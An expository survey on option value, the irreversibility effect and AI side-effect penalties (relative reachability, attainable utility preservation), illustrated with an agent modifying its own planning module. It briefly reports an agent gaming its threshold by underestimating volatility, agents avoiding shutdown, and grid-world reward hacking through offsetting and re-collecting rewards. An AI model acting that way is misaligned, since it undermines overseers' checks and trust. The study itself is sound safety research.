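This holds if waiting is best both with and without news, but not in general. The left side is the value of information, which Hanemann had already distinguished from quasi-option value (QOV). For the planning module, the value of information is only half of QOV.

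*The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) identifies the flaws in the proof. It splits DPOV into QOV and a "pure postponement value", V^p(0) − V(1), which is the gain or loss from acting later instead of now when no new information will arrive. For the module this is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and adding it to the QOV of 1 gives the correct DPOV of 0.5. Traeger observes that this formula covers the case in which waiting is best with learning, but acting is best for someone who must choose now or never.

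Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, responded to an early version of this criticism and partly defended Fisher. They argue that Fisher may have had in mind only projects that nobody would begin in the first period, with or without news. Under that restriction the subtraction is valid, but part of the claim still fails. Suppose that installing the new module today would interrupt other work, causing an extra loss of 2 that the agent can avoid by waiting. V(1) falls to −1, so even an agent that expects no news will wait. QOV is still 1, but DPOV is now 1.5, because it also includes the SOV of 0.5. The claim also requires that never acting be worth as much as being able to act later without news. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt's derivation contains this condition, but their closing statement omits it.

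Fisher conceded in a one-page reply (2005) that QOV and DPOV are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). Traeger's formula identifies those cases. When waiting is best, the two values are equal if SOV equals the positive part of NPV. When acting now is best, they are equal only if QOV is zero. Although the algebra is settled, the OECD chapter on quasi-option value still confuses the two concepts. It cites Traeger for the difference between them and then concludes that they are the same. Its preferred definition of QOV is actually DPOV whenever waiting is best.

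The *Finance Framework* paper also expresses both values in terms of financial options. DPOV is the "time value" of a call option, the part of its price that exceeds what the holder would get if the option had to be used now or never. QOV is the value of an option to buy or an option to sell, whichever is smaller. In Dixit and Pindyck's version of the widget factory, which doubles all of Pindyck's dollar amounts, DPOV is $173 and QOV is $227. The *Finance Framework* paper concludes that QOV has little practical use, because it does not respond to the benefits available today and gives the right decision only when SOV is added to it. Traeger considers DPOV the simpler decision rule but sees more use in QOV, because QOV and SOV together show how much of the case for waiting comes from learning and how much from being able to act later even without learning.

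### A charge or a threshold

QOV does not depend on today's benefits, which is an advantage for someone designing a penalty. The designer can set the charge for an irreversible action without knowing how much the agent would gain from it in the first period, and the agent can then weigh the charge against that gain. DPOV is unsuitable as a charge because it is already net of the benefits of acting. An agent that considers installing the new module only now or never expects to gain 1 by installing it, so a charge equal to the DPOV of 0.5 would not stop it. The designer can use DPOV to test whether the agent should wait, which it should if DPOV is positive.

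The continuous-time model provides a threshold instead. A designer could forbid an agent to replace a module until the new one is worth, say, twice what the agent gives up by replacing the old one. This rule fits the planning module badly, although it seems easier than computing QOV because it needs no list of the news that might arrive. The new module's quality is fixed and unknown, whereas McDonald and Siegel's decision-maker knows the current value and faces changes in it. Test results would move the agent's estimate by less and less as evidence accumulates, so the volatility would not be constant. The example also sets the old module's value to 0, which is harmless when comparing differences but makes a ratio meaningless.

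The threshold also depends on figures that firms can often take from markets. For an oil field or an apartment building, a firm can estimate V from the prices of similar assets, σ from past price changes, and δ from income relative to price. Pindyck's derivation requires spanning, meaning that some traded asset or combination of assets moves exactly with V. Pindyck expects this to hold for most commodities but perhaps not for a new product unrelated to existing ones. A change to an agent's own code is more like the new product, because nobody trades claims on how well a planning module will serve a particular agent's goal. The change therefore has no market price, price history or matching portfolio.

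A designer can still compute a threshold without these data. Pindyck shows that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the best later decisions, leads to a formula of the same form, with a chosen discount rate ρ in place of r. But without spanning, no theory determines the correct ρ unless the analyst makes restrictive assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. McDonald and Siegel accept a similar reliance on judgment for the Everglades canal, where V is only the analysts' best guess at the gain in social welfare. For self-modification, the designer would have to guess σ and δ as well. With both rates at 4%, the agent can act once the benefit is 1.42 times the cost if the designer guesses 10% volatility, but must wait until it is 3.73 times the cost if the guess is 40%. If the agent supplies the estimate, it can lower its own threshold by underestimating the volatility.

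## When the prospect of learning does not favour waiting

Quasi-option value (QOV) and the real-options threshold both count in favour of waiting. Behind them is a more general claim, which economists call the irreversibility effect: someone who expects to learn more should commit to less now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define it for choices of any size. Let x̂ be the first-period choice that leaves the most freedom later. Let x* be the best choice for someone who expects more informative news, and x** the best choice for someone who expects less informative news. The effect holds if

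|x* − x̂| ≤ |x** − x̂|,

so that better news never moves the best choice further from the flexible one.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that the effect always holds for all-or-nothing choices. One source of news is more informative than another if everyone deciding about the same unknown does at least as well with it. More informative news can add to the value of waiting but not to the value of acting irreversibly, so anyone who would wait for less informative news would also wait for more informative news. But the proof, like the QOV rule, assumes that news arrives whatever the decision-maker does and that the option to act stays open.

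### When only acting produces the news

Freeman, who disputed that QOV is always positive, also examined a case in which a planner learns the consequences of development only by developing. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. They doubt the example is typical, because research on wild plants, for instance, does not require developing the land.

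Suppose the new planning module still has the original payoffs, +3 or −2 per period at even odds, but nobody can learn its quality without running it.

| Course of action | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then decide without news | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install the new module and delete the old copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Run the new module, keep the old copy, then choose | 0.5 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 | 2 |

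Waiting was worth 1.5 when a test result was coming, but it is now worth 0.5 because an agent that waits learns nothing. Irrevocable replacement is still worth 1, and a reversible trial is worth 2.

QOV is zero here because V^l(0) and V^p(0) are equal. A designer who set the penalty for installing the module and deleting the old copy equal to QOV would therefore impose no penalty, and an agent choosing only between that action and waiting would be right to go ahead. But its expected payoff would be 1 lower than with the trial, because it could be stuck with a bad module in the second period. This expected loss equals QOV in the original example. The penalty should now apply to deleting the old copy, with none for running the new module.

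A trial can be worthwhile even if the new module is probably worse. If the chance of +3 is only 30%, the module has an expected value of −0.5 per period, and an agent that could not learn more would keep the old one. A trial has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period but gives the agent a 30% chance of gaining 3 in the second, so its expected value is 0.4. With these payoffs, a trial is better than never installing the module whenever the chance of +3 is above 25%.

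Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development is needed to obtain the information. Freeman assumed that any amount, however small, reveals everything. On that assumption, the agent in the 30% case should run the new module on very few of its tasks. Running it on a tenth of them would lose 0.05 instead of 0.5 and raise the value of the trial to 0.85. But if the module fails only on rare and difficult tasks, a small trial may reveal almost nothing.

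These figures also assume that the trial does no lasting harm. Suppose the module has an even chance of being bad, and a bad module would cause permanent damage of H during the trial, in addition to its ordinary loss of 2. The trial is then worth 2 − H/2, which exceeds the 0.5 from waiting only if H is less than 3. The agent also has to restore the old copy after a bad result, and keeping a copy does not guarantee this.

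Whether software is more like the oil field or the wild plant depends on the fault. A developer can run a new module on recorded tasks in an isolated environment, which is research in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. Faults that appear only when real people use the module may require a live trial.

### Pilots that build skill

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can adopt an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and discloses holding investments whose value the subject may affect.

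In the model, the firm earns A·k·m per period from using AI, where A is the importance of the task, k the firm's own skill and m the quality of the technology. Adoption costs I, which the firm cannot recover. Today's technology has quality m₀, and next period's has an uncertain quality M. A firm that adopts now benefits immediately and also gains some skill, but its installed system captures only a fraction ρ of the later improvement. A firm that waits sees M before deciding, which is worth

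W = γE[max{Ak₀M − I, 0}],

where k₀ is its current skill. A pilot costs p and increases the firm's skill by ℓ, so its value is

P = −p + γE[max{A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0}].

The pilot is better than waiting if the extra skill raises the expected payoff from the later decision, after discounting, by more than the pilot costs.

In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, expected quality next period is 1.8 times today's. If an installed system captures 20% of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate adoption −0.098. If it captures 80%, immediate adoption is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari chose the parameters to show the different outcomes, so the figures are not estimates of what real firms gain.

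Unlike the trial of the planning module, this pilot produces no information. The firm will observe M whatever it does, and it knows in advance how much skill the pilot will add. Tewari leaves pilots that produce information to future work. The model therefore gives a reason for taking a small step early that does not depend on gaining information. For example, an agent's developers might build tests or a safe installation procedure that they can use for later modules, even if they discard the module they are trying out. This reason no longer applies if the skill is useful only for that module.

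As with other real options, greater uncertainty about M, with the same average, increases the value of both the pilot and waiting but does not change the value of immediate adoption. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to postpone full commitment without being a reason to choose waiting over the pilot.

### Choices of degree

An agent may be able to replace a tenth of its code or half of it, and Epstein's all-or-nothing proof does not cover such choices. For these, Epstein gives a condition that determines the direction of the effect. Let x₁ be the amount chosen in the first period and x₂ the amount chosen in the second. The unknown has possible values z₁, z₂ and so on. After the news, the decision-maker assigns them probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, written together as ξ. The value of making the best second-period choice is

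J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σ ξᵢU(x₁, x₂, zᵢ),

where U is the total payoff and x₁ may limit the available values of x₂. The condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x₁, which measures how much a little more x₁ is worth once the news is in. If this slope is a convex function of ξ, more informative news raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is concave, more informative news lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, some improvements in the news raise the best x₁ and others lower it.

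More informative news spreads the decision-maker's possible later beliefs further apart, while their average stays equal to the prior. This raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

Epstein applies the condition to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back. The farmland left after the first period is x₁. An extra unit of it adds no value later if the news makes the planner want to pave it anyway. Otherwise, its value is an average over the possible values of the unknown, and this average is linear in ξ. The slope is the larger of zero and this linear function, so it is convex. Better news therefore makes the planner leave more farmland, as the irreversibility effect predicts.

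The prospect of learning can also lead a person to save less. In Epstein's model, a person divides a fixed sum between three periods and cannot recover money once it is spent. Savings earn a known return after the first period and an uncertain one after the second. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, the person learns something about the uncertain return. Saving more at the start keeps more options open, so under the irreversibility effect, more informative news should increase saving. Epstein finds that this depends on the person's relative risk aversion, α. More informative news increases saving if α is below 1, has no effect if α equals 1, and reduces saving if α is above 1. A person with a high α wants consumption to be similar in every period. Because the news will improve the later periods, this person can spend more now.

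Suppose α = 2, there is no discounting, and money saved in the first period earns no interest, while money saved in the second period is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. The person should initially save 71.1% of the money without news and 70.3% with perfect news. The prospect of news therefore lowers initial saving instead of raising it, but only by 0.8 percentage points.

Narain and colleagues argue that such exceptions are rare. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold where the condition fails. They also dispute another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, a firm that buys machinery before learning the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of better information can make this firm buy either more machinery or less. They reply that the amount of machinery that keeps the firm flexible also varies.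 The firm can vary its output widely with few machines if workers can easily replace them, but needs many machines if they can't. If flexibility is measured by the range of possible output, the firm always moves towards it. The effect then holds, but only under a definition of flexibility that depends on the production technology.

They accept the savings case as a real exception. They attribute the reversal to an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, which their simulations separate from risk aversion. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) keep this exception in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*. An agent that simply adds up its rewards has no preference for spreading them evenly over time. For partial changes to such an agent's code, the farmland result is the better guide, provided that the first change affects later rewards only by limiting the agent's later choices.

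### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can itself allow irreversible harm, as it can in climate policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies this problem for pollutants that accumulate. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, because it cannot remove the pollution later. But it may also want to spend less on pollution control, because it cannot recover the money if the pollutant turns out to be harmless.

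An example shows how the second motive can prevail. A factory owner can install a filter for 4, either now or in the second period. The factory's emissions are equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If they are harmful, the first period's emissions cause permanent damage of 2 and the second period's cause 10. If no news is coming, waiting has an expected cost of 1 in the first period and at least 4 in the second, for a total of at least 5, so the owner should install the filter now for 4. If the owner will learn the truth before the second period, the expected cost of waiting falls to 1 + ½ × 4 = 3. Waiting is then better, so the prospect of learning leads to more irreversible pollution. But if the first period's emissions could cause damage of 6 instead of 2, waiting would have an expected cost of 3 + 2 = 5, and the owner should install the filter now despite the coming news.

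An agent whose old module may have a security flaw faces a similar choice. Deleting the module is irreversible, but so is any leak of private data that occurs while the agent waits to learn more.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, challenged a common view among climate advisers that the irreversibility effect justifies stronger action now. They showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether the prospect of learning favours stronger or weaker action now. They then added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect better information about the damage. The model dates from 1994, so this is weak evidence about the right climate policy today, but it shows that the reversal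 also occurs outside contrived examples.

The balance can also change with the amount of uncertainty. In a continuous-time model, Saphores and Carr find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities oppose each other. Large enough uncertainty favours cutting emissions immediately. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today. Whether emissions should be higher or lower depends on the particular costs and benefits over time.

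Sometimes the decision-maker can avoid committing either way. Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. The trial of the planning module has the same advantage over permanent installation.

### When the opportunity may expire

Waiting loses value if the option might disappear before the news arrives. In the original planning-module example, waiting is worth 1.5 and immediate, irrevocable replacement is worth 1. If there is a chance e that the new module will be unavailable in the second period, waiting is worth 1.5(1 − e). Immediate replacement is better if e is above one third.

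In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which information improves while opportunities expire. They model these decisions as a Markov decision process (a set of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards) divided into stages. At each stage, some actions are about to expire and others will remain available in the next. Ending the stage, which brings new information, counts as an expiring action.

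To decide whether to postpone the persistent actions, Liu and colleagues compare three values:

- J_now is the value of carrying out the best persistent action now.
- J_delay is the value of choosing a persistent action now and carrying it out in the next stage.
- J_adapt is the value of waiting for the news and then choosing.

The advantage of deferral over acting now is

J_adapt − J_now = (J_adapt − J_delay) − (J_now − J_delay).

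The first bracket is the gain from information, and the second is the loss from delay. In the original module example, the three values are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The gain from information is 1, which equals QOV, and the loss from delay is 0.5, so waiting is better by 0.5.

In general, Liu and colleagues use an upper limit on the delay cost that covers every persistent action. If the information gain is at least as large as this limit, the agent can restrict its current choice to the expiring actions without losing value. Suppose an agent can copy its old module to a storage service only today, but can install the new module today or tomorrow. If the information gain meets the limit, the agent should consider only the copy today and leave the installation until later. If the delay cost may exceed the information gain, this test is inconclusive, and the agent has to compare each persistent action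 with the best expiring one.

The result assumes that the persistent actions will remain possible whatever the news is. The delay cost must include every later effect of postponement, so it may not be zero even when there is no fee for waiting. The result also assumes that the news arrives when the stage ends, so it does not apply to an agent that can learn only by taking one of the persistent actions.

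In one experiment, a shop orders stock from two suppliers. The cheap one accepts orders only on Monday, before a forecast update, while the expensive one also accepts them on Thursday. All orders arrive the following Monday, so postponing an order from the expensive supplier costs nothing. A learning program that could order from the expensive supplier only on Thursday earned 132.5 more per test episode (95% confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0) than one that could order from it on either day. Liu and colleagues then limited the cheap supplier's capacity and added a surcharge to the expensive supplier's Thursday orders. Exact calculations showed that ordering from the expensive supplier on Monday became necessary in some situations once the surcharge exceeded about 0.54 times the cheap supplier's unit price.

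A shorter list of actions also makes learning easier, so the calculations are better evidence for the theory than the learning program's earnings. With a surcharge of 1, banning early orders from the expensive supplier reduced the best achievable return by an average of 2.6 in the situations examined, yet the learning program earned 209.9 more over whole episodes with the ban than without it. In a separate cash-management task with five accounts, a conventional optimisation program made the same transfers with and without the restriction on early actions.

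Competition can have much the same effect as an expiry date. Tewari represents competition as a fixed cost subtracted from the values of waiting and piloting, which makes immediate adoption more attractive. The model does not include how rivals would respond.

### Conditions that change the case for waiting

| Condition | Effect on the case for waiting |
|---|---|
| News arrives whether or not the agent acts | Raises it |
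| Only acting produces news | Lowers it, and favours a reversible trial if one is possible |
| A cheap pilot builds skill that will be useful later | Lowers the case for doing nothing |
| An installed system would miss most later improvements | Raises the case for postponing full commitment |
| The choice is one of degree, and the first step matters later only as a limit on further choices | Raises it, if news is coming |
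| The decision-maker strongly prefers even consumption over time | Can lower the case for saving resources |
| Acting has an unrecoverable cost that the agent can postpone | Raises it, if news is coming |
| Permanent damage accumulates during the wait | Lowers it |
| The option to act may expire before the news arrives | Lowers it |

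## Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Alignment researchers developed side-effect penalties for designers who lack the forecasts that the economic formulas require. These designers have specified a task but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

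r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ·d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task and b is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the agent's current state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the weight λ sets how much that number counts.

In one of their examples, an agent crossing a room can save a little time by walking into a vase and breaking it. In another, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would prevent the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward. With a suitable weight, the penalty exceeds the small gain from breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

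### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the situation when the agent began. This works well when only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail when other things change too, using a grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten, nobody can reach any state in which the dish still exists. An agent penalized for such losses relative to the starting state therefore takes the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

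The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent incurs no penalty for the meal.

But the inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own work, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another grid world, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every later step. After collecting the reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

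*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had acted as before but skipped its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is penalized at most once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it.

However, some offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Under a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The open door is then part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the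 agent no reason to close it.

Krakovna at first considered the stepwise baseline the best choice but gave up this view because of the door example, according to a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Krakovna now attributes much of the vase problem to the task reward, which is given once for the rescue and not taken away if the vase breaks later. In an early version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again. A designer who rewarded the agent at every step where the vase was intact could use the inaction baseline without giving the agent an incentive to break the vase.

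That solution works for a vase, but it requires the designer to reward every lasting benefit of the task. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that if an agent found a cure for cancer, nobody could list all the good consequences of people living longer. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent accept harmful side effects, and that many tasks have no distinct completed state.

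### Why unreachability is too coarse

A deviation measure has to say how far the current state is from the baseline. One candidate is the difficulty of getting back. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x as

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where γᵣ is a discount factor that the designer can choose separately from the one for rewards. If the agent can reach y for certain in three steps, its reachability is γᵣ³. If it can never reach y, the reachability is 0. With γᵣ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving. To calculate it, one sets Reach(y; y) = 1 and, for every other state x, uses

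Reach(x; y) = γᵣ · max over a of Σ P(z | x, a)·Reach(z; y),

where the sum runs over the possible next states z.

The unreachability measure is 1 − Reach(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline. Any action that makes the baseline permanently unreachable gives the maximum value of 1, so an agent that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as an agent that breaks a hundred. Worse, if the baseline is the starting state, an agent that has already broken one vase can break the other 99 with no further penalty.

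The same fault appears in the box environment of Leike and colleagues. The longer route leaves the box movable, but the agent still cannot restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one, which leaves the box stuck in a corner.

### Relative reachability

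Relative reachability (RR) asks how many states the agent has made harder to reach, instead of asking only about the baseline. If |S| is the number of states, the measure is

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max{Reach(b; x) − Reach(s; x), 0},

where the sum runs over every state x. Each term is the loss in the reachability of one state. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so they cannot compensate for losses elsewhere.

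Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two vases and an agent that can break either of them or do nothing. The world has four states, and nobody can repair a vase. Suppose both vases are intact and the agent breaks vase 1. The baseline is the state with both intact. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From the baseline | After breaking vase 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
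| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, so RR is 1.9/4 = 0.475. Without discounting, it is 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent then breaks vase 2, only one of the four states remains reachable, and the undiscounted RR relative to the original state rises to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

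RR penalizes breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one. Because each vase is either intact or broken, breaking one halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Breaking k vases therefore gives an undiscounted RR penalty of 1 − (½)ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.992 for seven and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. After the first seven, breaking the other 93 adds less than 0.01. This happens because RR gives equal weight to every combination of broken and intact vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving greater weight to states that people value more, with the weights possibly learned from human feedback.

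### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, which the agent does not pursue but uses to measure what it could still achieve. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return the agent could obtain by that function if it took action a now and pursued Rᵢ from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

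PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

Because the formula compares each action with ∅, it uses the stepwise inaction baseline, and doing nothing incurs no penalty. The scaling term makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty and the scale would both grow tenfold, and the agent would behave as before. This version of the scale requires positive auxiliary rewards, but a designer can instead use the penalty of some mild action as the scale.

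For the two vases, suppose that γ = 0.9 and the designer chooses three auxiliary functions. One gives a point for every step in which vase 1 is intact, another does the same for vase 2, and the last gives a point for every step in which both are broken. A point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent is in the state with both vases intact and considers breaking vase 1:

| Auxiliary function | Q for doing nothing | Q for breaking vase 1 | Absolute change |
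|---|---|---|---|
| Vase 1 intact | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Vase 2 intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both broken | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0.81 |

After breaking vase 1, the agent can collect only the current step's point from the first function. The last function's value goes up because the agent is one step closer to having both vases broken. The penalty is 9.81 and the scale is 27.29, a ratio of 0.36. With λ = 0.67, the default weight in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent will break the vase only if it gains more than 0.24 by doing so.

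AUP penalizes breaking the second vase more than the first. With vase 1 already broken, breaking vase 2 has an unscaled penalty of 9.9, and the scale has fallen to 18.1, so the scaled penalty is 0.55. RR instead adds 0.5 for the first vase and only 0.25 for the second. The measures differ because AUP divides each loss by what the agent could still achieve, while RR divides by the fixed number of all states.

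### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues write both measures in the general form Σ wₓ·f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)), where x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of it the agent can attain from a given state, and wₓ is its weight. The function f determines which differences count. For RR, the sources are states, Vₓ is reachability, every weight is 1/|S|, and f counts only decreases. For attainable utility, the sources are reward functions and f takes the absolute value.

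To get RR from attainable utility, the designer assigns each state an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can receive this reward only once, the reward's discounted value is γᵣᴺ, which equals the state's reachability. The designer must also count only decreases in attainable value. Counting increases too would include the two gains in the first vase table, 0.1 and 0.09, and raise the deviation from 0.475 to 0.52.

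Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable mainly so that it has less to gain from avoiding shutdown, since staying on would preserve its ability to pursue nearly every goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every increase in capability makes it harder for the agent to make changes people want. In the conveyor-belt world, the absolute version always penalises taking the vase off the belt. Without discounting, the decrease-only version does not, because the agent can put the vase back.

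### Delayed effects

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at the next step, so the current state looks harmless. By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline.

Inaction rollouts address this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer runs one prediction from the current state and another from the baseline, and compares them. Krakovna and colleagues average the values along each prediction:

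rollout value = (1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where Vₖ is the value k steps ahead. Suppose V is 1 while the agent can still save the vase and 0 afterwards, and the vase will break two steps from now. The rollout value is then (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.19 if γ = 0.9. If the agent had left the vase alone, the value would be 1. The agent therefore incurs a loss of 0.81 when it puts the vase on the belt, before anything has broken.

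Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single later time, nine steps ahead in their experiments. This is simpler but leaves out anything that happens afterward. Both methods need a model that can predict the consequences of doing nothing.

### The original experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and deviation measure in the sushi, vase and box worlds. Their agent used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. In the table, "safe" means that the agent learned the desired behaviour:

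| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Safe | Unsafe if discounted | Unsafe |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| RR | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| RR | Inaction | Safe | Safe only if undiscounted and decrease-only | Safe |
| RR | Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
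| Attainable utility | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Safe | Unsafe with absolute changes, mixed with decreases only | Safe |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The only penalties that succeeded everywhere were RR and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and the undiscounted, decrease-only version of RR with the inaction baseline. With unreachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, but the penalty had no influence on its choices. The moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1.

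An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale from 0 (unsafe behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). These two environments mostly test whether a penalty introduces new misbehaviour. Only the box world, where the unpenalised agent scored 0, tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect.

The researchers also gave the penalties favourable conditions. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each environment, and reported the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance, which a real designer would not have. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The results are therefore good evidence about which designs fail even when well tuned, but weaker evidence that the others would work elsewhere.

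Turner and colleagues used similar grid worlds. In four of them, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, rescue a vase then put it back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. A fifth involved an off-switch. Each run used 30 auxiliary reward functions with random values between 0 and 1 for every state, so they contained no information about what the designer wanted.

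An ordinary Q-learning agent cornered the crate and bumped into the person. AUP agents avoided both faults, as well as those in the other two worlds. As predicted, an AUP agent stopped the pallet when given the starting-state baseline and put the vase back when given the inaction baseline. Counting only decreases made no difference in these four worlds. RR failed with the vase, but Turner and colleagues had given it the inaction baseline and discounting. They expected it to pass with the stepwise baseline, so the comparison is stronger evidence about baselines than about the relative merits of measuring states and goals.

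They varied the number of auxiliary functions in the crate world and found that five random ones were enough to discourage the side effect. They argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to discourage it. The example of the two vases suggests why so few can suffice. Breaking one vase removes half of the states, so a random function's highest-valued state has a ½ probability of being among those lost. The chance that all five functions keep theirs is (½)⁵, or about 3%. But if a side effect removed only 1% of the states, all five would keep their best state about 95% of the time, so random functions are most useful against damage that removes a large share of the agent's options.

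### Larger environments

Exact RR requires computing the reachability of every state from every other state. A world containing only 20 vases has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical beyond grid worlds, and suggest using a set of representative states. They also define a version that gives credit for reaching states similar to the target. AUP avoids the pairwise calculation because the agent learns only one Q-function for each auxiliary goal, but even that is difficult when the agent sees images instead of a short list of states.

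The first test at a larger scale used SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley wrote that RR and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the task reward included no penalty for damaging the green patterns nearby.

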